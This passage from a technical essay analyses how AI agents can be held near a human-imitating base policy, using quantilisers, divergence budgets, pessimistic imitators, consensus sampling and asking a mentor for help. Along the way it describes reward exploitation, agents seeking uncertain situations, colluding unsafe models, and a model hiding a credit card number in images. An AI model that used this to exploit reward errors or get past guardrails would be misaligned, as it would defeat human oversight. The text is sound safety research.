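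This multiplies the base probability of each output in the top tenth by 10 and reduces the rest to zero. It is the best policy under a ratio cap of 1/q, because raising the best outputs to the cap until the probability runs out earns the most reward. A bad event with base probability p has probability at most p/q. Expected harm is likewise at most 1/q times the base policy's, whatever form the harm takes and however wrong the reward is. Taking the best of n samples gives the same kind of guarantee with a factor of n, because an output can't be chosen unless it is among the samples.

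A KL constraint does not provide this protection, so the policy is freer to exploit rare outputs. The quantiliser with q = 10% has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the base policy, but another policy with the same divergence can produce a disaster 20% of the time even if the base policy would produce it only once in a million times.

The guarantee weakens when designers loosen the cap. Kwa and colleagues analyse a policy that chooses at random among outputs whose proxy reward is above a threshold. This policy is a quantiliser whose fraction q shrinks as the threshold rises. If the proxy's error is independent of true utility and has sufficiently heavier tails, expected true utility falls to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error is light-tailed and some further conditions hold, expected true utility rises without limit. A very selective quantiliser is therefore no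 safer from extreme reward errors than a KL penalty, although a moderately selective one is.

Quantilising each decision separately also loosens the overall limit. If an agent quantilises 20 decisions with q = 10%, a particular sequence of actions can become up to 10²⁰ times as probable as under π₀. One cap for the whole episode avoids this, but it leaves little room for improvement. If the base policy gives each preferred action a probability of 50%, a cap of R = 10 lets the new policy make only three of them certain, since three make the sequence 2³ = 8 times as probable and a fourth would make it 16 times.

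The same limit applies to brilliant ideas. If the base policy would produce a cure for a disease in one attempt in a billion, a quantiliser with q = 10% produces it in at most one attempt in 100 million.

### When the base policy's probability comes from ignorance

Like KL divergence, the other measures use only π₀'s probabilities, so they cannot distinguish the imitator's ignorance from real variation in the demonstrator's behavior. But they differ in how quickly the danger shrinks as the imitator learns. An imitator that follows Laplace's rule assigns probability 1/(n+2) to an action the demonstrator has declined n times. Using the budgets from the earlier comparison, the next table shows how many times the demonstrator must decline the action before the trained policy can take it at most 1% of the time.

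| Measure | Budget | Refusals needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 2.3 nats | about 10¹⁰² |
| Chi-squared | 9 | about 90,000 |
| Ratio cap | 10 | about 1,000 |
| Total variation | 0.9 | no number is enough |

With chi-squared divergence or a ratio cap, then, an ordinary amount of data can rule a behaviour out for practical purposes.

This also partly closes the gap between the imitator and the demonstrator. If imitation training has brought KL(τ||π₀) for a whole episode down to a small ε, then π₀ gives any event that the demonstrators never cause a probability of at most ε. A ratio cap of R keeps the event's probability under the trained policy to at most Rε. For ε = 0.001 and the budgets above, that probability can be up to 1% under the ratio cap, just under 10% under chi-squared and 43% under KL. The bounds also cover agents that seek out uncertain situations, because the event's probability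 under π₀ includes the chance that π₀ gets into the situation. Suppose π₀ opens an unfamiliar shared drive 1% of the time and, once there, deletes files at once half the time. The trained policy can then do both in at most 5% of episodes under the ratio cap, 22% under chi-squared and 56% under KL.

The incentive to seek such situations is weaker but still present. With a chi-squared penalty at λ = 0.1, the delivery vehicle would gain a bonus of 1.4 on the unmarked track and about 0.05 on an ordinary road. On the track, it would drive 18 km/h faster than π₀ predicts. With a KL penalty, its bonus on the track would be 5, and it would drive 100 km/h faster than π₀ predicts.

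The stricter measures are hard to use on long outputs. Ono and colleagues found that summaries were best at about 100 nats from the base model. A policy at that distance has a chi-squared divergence of at least e¹⁰⁰ − 1, and it needs a ratio cap of at least e¹⁰⁰, or about 3 × 10⁴³. Much of this distance probably comes from many small changes in wording, whose probability ratios multiply across a text. A designer who allows these changes has to set a budget so large that the stricter measures protect only against events rarer than 1 in 3 × 10⁴³, as a KL budget of 100 nats does. The stricter measures are therefore better suited to short outputs, or to a coarse description of what the agent does, than to the full text.

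The bounds on whole episodes also assume that the trained policy starts from situations like those in the demonstrators' record. If a company moves all its files to a new kind of drive, every episode starts in a situation the demonstrators never faced. The base policy may still be confident that a careful person would ask before deleting anything, and then a ratio cap or a chi-squared budget keeps deletion rare. But if it gives deletion a probability of one half because it doesn't know what a careful person would do, making deletion certain takes only a KL divergence of 0.7 nats, a chi-squared divergence of 1, a ratio of 2 or a total variation distance of 0.5. A budget tight enough to prevent that would also stop the policy from committing to one option whenever the base policy is evenly split between two ordinary ones. Protection therefore has to come from the base policy itself, for example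 one that withholds probability when it doesn't know what the demonstrator would do.

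## Base policies that withhold probability when uncertain

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, describes an imitator that withholds probability when it is uncertain. It gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to act. Cohen and colleagues propose using this pessimistic imitator as the base policy and keeping the KL constraint unchanged.

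### The lowest plausible probability

Like a Bayesian imitator, the pessimistic imitator weights its hypotheses about the demonstrator by how well they have predicted her choices so far. It then ranks them by weight and keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Designers set α between 0 and 1. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis gives it.

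Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and give two possible actions probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), (0.8, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7) and (0, 1). With α = 0.1, the imitator keeps the third hypothesis because its weight of 0.15 is more than a tenth of 0.95, the total weight of the first three. It drops the fourth because 0.05 is less than a tenth of 1, the total weight of all four. The lowest probability that any of the three remaining hypotheses gives is 0.3 for the first action and 0.1 for the second. These add up to 0.4, so the imitator asks for help with probability 0.6.

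| α | Hypotheses kept | Probabilities of the two actions | Probability of asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.8 and 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 60% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0 and 0.1 | 90% |

A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which makes the imitator more cautious and increases the number of requests.

This imitator can distinguish the two situations that a KL constraint treats the same because the base model gives a 50% probability to deleting files at once in both. If the demonstrator deletes at once half the time, every plausible hypothesis gives each action about 50%, so the imitator gives each nearly 50% and rarely asks for help. If she has a fixed but unknown habit, one hypothesis gives deletion 100% and another gives it zero. The lowest probability that any hypothesis gives is then zero for both actions, so the imitator is certain to ask, and her first answer shows which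 habit she has.

The twin programs behind Theorem 1, which predict reward-seeking after an unprecedented event, also lose their effect. When the policy takes the minimum probability across the kept hypotheses, adding a hypothesis can only lower an action's probability, so a twin in the kept set causes a request for help. The demonstrator then acts normally, and the twin loses weight. The requests will recur, however, because other twins predict reward-seeking after later events.

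### Why closeness to this imitator is closeness to the demonstrator

Theorem 4 of Cohen and colleagues states that any policy π within b nats of the pessimistic imitator π₀ is also within b nats of the demonstrator τ, provided that the true description of the demonstrator is always among the kept hypotheses. The pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. Since τ is one of those hypotheses, π₀(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action. Therefore ln(π/π₀) ≥ ln(π/τ) for every action, and averaging over π's actions gives KL(π||π₀) ≥ KL(π||τ).

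An ordinary imitator lacks this property. In the earlier example, a policy could delete files immediately half the time while diverging from the imitator by 1.61 nats, although the demonstrators did so one time in a billion. With a pessimistic base policy that meets the condition, the same behaviour uses at least 9.67 nats of the budget, which is its true divergence from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators never delete files immediately, the pessimistic policy gives that action zero probability, and no finite budget allows it. Cohen and colleagues summarise the new principle as "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

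The imitator's probabilities can add up to less than one. If they add up to 0.4, a policy that always acts diverges from the imitator by at least ln(1/0.4), or 0.92 nats, on that decision alone. If they are all zero, every policy that acts has infinite divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore allow the trained policy to refuse to choose an action, and recommend that it ask for help when it refuses. Designers can decide how much utility to assign to an interrupted history, and setting it to zero encourages the policy to act whenever the constraint allows.

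That choice also removes the incentive to seek out uncertainty. With a Bayesian imitator, the unfamiliar shared drive was worth more to the agent than an ordinary folder. If the hypotheses about what the demonstrator would do there completely contradict each other, the pessimistic imitator assigns no probability to either action. The shared drive is then worth zero, so the agent does better in the ordinary folder. This preference for the ordinary folder would be weaker if designers also credited the agent with whatever the demonstrator achieves after taking over.

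### Keeping the truth in the set

Theorem 3, from the earlier paper, shows that if the true hypothesis has prior weight w and α is less than δ · w, that hypothesis stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − δ.

The truth can drop out only if its weight falls below α, which is less than δ times its starting value. This requires the average of all the hypotheses to have given the demonstrator's choices more than 1/δ times the probability that the truth gave them. When the truth generates the data, this ratio behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets. The chance that such a gambler ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the chance of reaching 100 is at most 1%.

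If the true demonstrator has a prior weight of one in a million and δ = 1%, α has to be below 10⁻⁸. If the shortest program that describes the demonstrator is 1,000 bits long and its prior weight depends only on its length, α has to be below about 10⁻³⁰³. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* offers no general way to estimate this prior weight and lists the choice of α as one of its main weaknesses.

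Its other main weakness is that it assumes the true demonstrator is among its hypotheses. No computer model will match a person exactly. If the best hypothesis gives an action a one-in-a-billion chance when the demonstrator would never take it, a policy can take that action with certainty at a KL divergence of 20.7 nats. The barrier is then finite, though much higher than if the hypothesis gave the action a 1% chance. The paper suggests that an imitator would plausibly keep bad events unlikely if its best hypothesis does, but does not prove this.

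The guarantee also depends on whose actions count as evidence. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda update the weights only on actions that the demonstrator chose. In the later paper by Cohen and colleagues, the weights depend on the whole history, and Theorem 3 assumes that the demonstrator generated the data. If designers let the trained policy's own actions count, the policy could shift weight away from the true hypothesis. Each time it takes an action that has a probability of 1% under the true hypothesis and 50% under a rival, the odds in favour of the rival are multiplied by 50. Under Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's rule, the betting argument holds however the agent behaves between requests.

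### What the bound on requests leaves open

The main result on the cost of help concerns θ, the probability of asking at each step. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the expected sum of θ³ over an unlimited future is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³,

where |A| is the number of available actions. Requests must therefore become rarer over time. But cubing makes small probabilities tiny, so the total number of requests can still be infinite. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to only 2.6, while the expected number of requests would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and would keep growing.

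The bound is also extremely loose. For two actions, w = 10⁻⁶ and α = 10⁻⁸, it is about 5 × 10³¹, so an imitator could ask for help at every one of its first 10³¹ steps and still satisfy it. Because α has to be smaller than w, the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. The paper calls this dependence disappointing and says a better rate may be possible.

A small simulation in the same paper went much better than its theoretical bound of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ suggests. A travel agent recommends restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. She chooses each feature for each client with a fixed probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which gives 531,441 hypotheses about her. A client leaves if the recommendations clearly stop matching what the client wants. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps with α = 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked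 for help 487 times on average, and no client left. Only three in eight steps call for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of its recommendations.

The simulation is easy in one important respect, because the same three clients keep coming back. The paper suggests letting the demonstrator make the first N choices, so that the true hypothesis gains weight before the imitator takes over. This works quickly if many hypotheses disagree during those N steps. It does little to test a hypothesis like "she never deletes without asking, except on shared drives" if no shared drive comes up. Such hypotheses are the reason to use a pessimistic imitator, which must ask the demonstrator when the new situation arrives in order to resolve them.

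Asking the demonstrator for help can be a minor inconvenience when an agent is recommending a restaurant, but it is useless when a car has half a second to brake. Cohen and colleagues accept that the continuing need for human oversight may be a significant drawback. The demonstrator may also be facing the situation for the first time when the agent hands over control. The theorems still take her policy as the standard of safety, so they don't protect against her mistakes.

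### Ensembles

Nobody can compute the pessimistic imitator over all programs, and Cohen and colleagues say that approximating it tractably is an open question. They therefore have no experiment on their remedy, only one on the failure.

The obvious approximation is to train an ensemble of imitators and use the lowest probability that any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction, but are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Taking the minimum over five networks protects against deletion only if at least one of them assigns deletion a probability as low as the demonstrator's. Networks with the same architecture and training data may all generalize from the record to shared drives in the same wrong way. In Rudner and colleagues' robot experiments,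 base policies that took their variance from ensembles of networks did badly, which gives some reason to worry.

Another option is to use an adversary to search for the missing hypothesis. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020), a forum post, describes a hypothetical adversary for a related agent that is pessimistic about rewards instead of about a demonstrator. The adversary takes the agent's plan and looks for a simple model of the world that fits past observations but makes the plan look bad. For an imitator, it would look for a simple model of the demonstrator that fits her record but implies she would never take the proposed action. This could find objections that five similar networks all miss, but the protection would depend on how good the adversary is.

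### Consensus sampling

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, arrive at nearly the same rule from a different problem. At least s of their k models are safe, but nobody knows which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average of all k probabilities. If it rejects the output, it tries again, and after R rejections it returns nothing.

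With s = 1 and R = 1, the chance of returning a particular output equals the lowest probability that any of the models gives it. The pessimistic imitator uses the same rule, except that it asks for help where this method returns no answer. Further attempts raise every output's probability by the same factor, which is at most R. The table applies this to the three hypotheses kept in the earlier example.

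| Attempts R | No answer | Probabilities of the two actions | Loosening in nats | Upper limit, ln R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.30 and 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.59 and 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.91 | 2.30 |

If the demonstrator's true policy is one of the models, a policy within b nats of the consensus sampler is within b + ln R nats of the demonstrator, where R is the number of attempts. With ten attempts, almost no requests here go unanswered, and a policy within 10 nats of the consensus sampler is within 12.3 nats of the demonstrator. If even one model gives an output zero probability, the algorithm can't produce it, however many attempts it makes.

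The loosening applies to each use of the algorithm, so an agent that used it separately for 20 decisions with R = 10 could lose up to 46 nats. Using it once for a complete text avoids this, but then the models' distributions over complete texts have to overlap. Kalai and colleagues warn that even harmless language models may overlap very little, because small differences in wording multiply over the length of the output. Working token by token doesn't solve this. If the models share 90% of their probability at each token, an agent taking the minimum would get through 100 tokens without a request about once in 38,000 tries.

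They point out that overlap is more natural where the possible answers are tightly specified, as in yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas. This suggests applying the minimum to the software assistant's choice between deleting and asking, and using a looser constraint for the wording of its messages. Designers would again have to say which choices matter.

Kalai and colleagues' experiment with images shows the algorithm working when overlap is high. Two of the three image sources were the same ordinary image model, so they overlapped perfectly. The third secretly encoded a fictitious credit card number in its pictures and put all its probability on its own encoded picture. With s = 2, the algorithm returned none of the encoded pictures on 30 prompts, and the share of prompts without an answer fell from 37% with one attempt to zero with four. They call the experiment a sanity check. Separately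 trained models would be a much harder test.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for withholding answers too often. It also argues that unsafe models can collude by giving very low probability to safe answers, which makes the algorithm relatively more likely to accept unsafe ones. However, the original bound still holds under collusion, because the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, whatever the other models do. Colluding models can increase the number of unanswered requests, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that with s = 1 a single hostile model can block every answer.

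*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* proposes an alternative, reliable consensus sampling, that always returns an output. After R rejections, it chooses among the rejected outputs. This adds a term to the bound on risk, (1−Z)ᴿ times the risk of the fallback choice, where Z is the overlap between the models. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with R. But with an overlap of 1% and ten attempts, the fallback would supply the answer 90% of the time, and reducing that to 1% would take about 460 attempts. A forced answer may be worthwhile for a chatbot whose users dislike refusals, but in a base policy it would restore the probability that the minimum had withheld because the models disagreed.

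### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

An agent could also ask for help because its situation is unlike any it has seen, without comparing hypotheses about the demonstrator. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) observes that nearly all of learning theory assumes no single mistake is too harmful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates why this assumption matters with an agent facing two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. No algorithm can guarantee a good choice without further information, which a mentor can supply.

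Their agent first works out what it would do, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If even that situation is too different, the agent asks for help. For example, before deleting files on the new kind of drive, the software assistant would look for the most similar case in which a person deleted files right away, and would probably find nothing close enough.

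The method requires what Plaut and colleagues call *local generalisation*. If the mentor's action was safe in one situation, it must be nearly as safe in a similar one, and the maximum loss of safety is proportional to the distance between the two situations. In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk does jump at 3 mm, the measure of similarity must treat the two sizes as far apart. The agent doesn't need to understand the measure, but it must be able to find the distance to its nearest precedent. Plaut and colleagues cite an earlier result showing that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without some such assumption.

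Under these and some standard assumptions, the agent's total added risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, goes to zero as its planned lifetime T grows. The number of requests grows as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million steps would need about 32,000 requests with one dimension and about 530,000, more than half of all steps, with ten. Even over a trillion steps, the share with ten dimensions would be 28%. Real situations have far more than ten dimensions, so a practical system would need a very compact measure of similarity.

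A situation can be unfamiliar even when the plausible hypotheses agree about what to do. If every plausible hypothesis predicts that a careful person asks before deleting anything anywhere, the pessimistic imitator can act on a new drive without help, while an agent that relies on distance may have to ask for help. But detecting unfamiliar situations is arguably easier than keeping a complete list of plausible demonstrators. Plaut and colleagues guarantee safety for their own agent, but they don't prove that its probabilities stay below the mentor's, as Theorem 4 requires. Cohen and colleagues say that the pessimistic imitator is the only agent of this kind shown to have that property.

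### Withholding answers because of predicted harm

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, including Cohen, 2026), a proposal from the research organisation LawZero, keeps the Bayesian average and withholds answers at a later stage. It describes a predictor trained to estimate how probable statements about the world are, given a fixed set of data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after it gives an answer. A separate guardrail uses the predictor to estimate the probability that releasing an answer or taking an action would cause a specified harm. The guardrail withholds the output if that estimate exceeds the one for staying silent by more than a set threshold.

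Open-mindedness adds caution here, as it does in Ebtekar and Cohen's design. Uncertainty about harm raises the estimated probability of harm, so the guardrail is more likely to block the action.

Averaging over hypotheses is still less cautious than taking the minimum. Suppose an action would be disastrous under one hypothesis, which has a weight of 1 in 10,000, and harmless under all the others. The predictor's estimate of the chance of disaster is then 1 in 10,000, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 in 1,000 allows the action. A system that kept every hypothesis with a weight of at least 1 in 100,000 and assumed the worst would stop and ask.

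Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about how rare such predictors are and how training selects among them. They measure danger by the ideal Bayesian estimate, not by what would actually happen, and leave open whether the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant hazards. They don't address the safety of agents built on the predictor. An agent trained by reward to get past the guardrail would have an incentive to find actions whose harm the guardrail underestimates, much as trained policies find errors in a reward model. The proposal could therefore complement a pessimistic base policy, but it doesn't show that such a policy is unnecessary.

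### Whether superhuman work requires inhuman acts

Perhaps the most serious objection to this approach is that the most useful things an advanced system could do are also things no human would do. A constraint that reliably excludes inhuman behaviour would then exclude curing a disease as well as causing a catastrophe. Cohen and colleagues partly concede this, saying that their approach could limit the potential of superhuman intelligence and that it offers a route only to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

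A policy can nevertheless achieve superhuman results through actions that people might well take. Suppose strong chess players find the best move one time in three, and a game lasts 40 moves. The probability of finding it every time is 1 in 3⁴⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁹, so no person will ever do it. But a policy that always finds the best move diverges from the players by only 40 · ln 3, or 44 nats. Research, programming and engineering also consist largely of steps that a competent person might take, and an agent that reliably chose the best of them could achieve much more than any person.

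Pessimism increases the number of nats the agent needs to play well. If disagreement among the hypotheses lowers the probability of the best move from one third to one sixth, the same game uses 72 nats, so the agent needs a larger budget or has to ask for help with some of the moves.

A budget of 44 nats also permits any disaster that the demonstrators would cause once in 10¹⁹ episodes. The pessimistic imitator makes a large budget reasonable only for outcomes that the demonstrators would cause with a probability of zero, or far less than one in 10¹⁹ per episode. This is a strong condition to place on people, who make typing errors and sometimes act out of character. A tighter budget makes the condition easier to meet, but the agent can then improve less on the people it imitates.

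The objection is harder to answer when the useful act has no human precedent, as might be true of some steps towards curing malaria. Some of these cases depend on how designers describe the action. Nobody would write down a particular string of 300 amino acids unaided, but a chemist might run a search program and synthesise whatever it returned. If the demonstrators use such tools, running the search is an ordinary action even if its result is extraordinary. Describing actions this way can also reintroduce danger, because "run this program and do what it outputs" is only as safe as the program.

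There is some theoretical support for the hope that a safe mentor need not limit an agent's performance. Plaut and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which an agent achieves the best possible long-run reward even though its mentor doesn't. The mentor only has to avoid unsafe actions and have some chance of taking the best one. The result assumes a finite number of situations and hypotheses. It also excludes any action the mentor would never take, as the pessimistic imitator does.

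Enough pessimism to make an agent safe may also leave it hardly acting. michaelcohen said his reward-based agent might never become particularly superhuman if it were pessimistic enough to be safe. Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, doubted that a method with no information about human values can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other techniques. Both remarks are about an agent with a different design, but α controls the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness in the pessimistic imitator.

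The objection is right that this constraint does not distinguish a brilliant unprecedented act from a disastrous one. Both have probability zero under the demonstrators, and either can happen only if a person decides to take it. For acts that can't be undone, it is reasonable to leave that decision to a person. Where mistakes do little harm and a program can check the results, as in proving theorems, the same restriction gives up a lot of capability for little safety, and developers have good reason to use a looser one.
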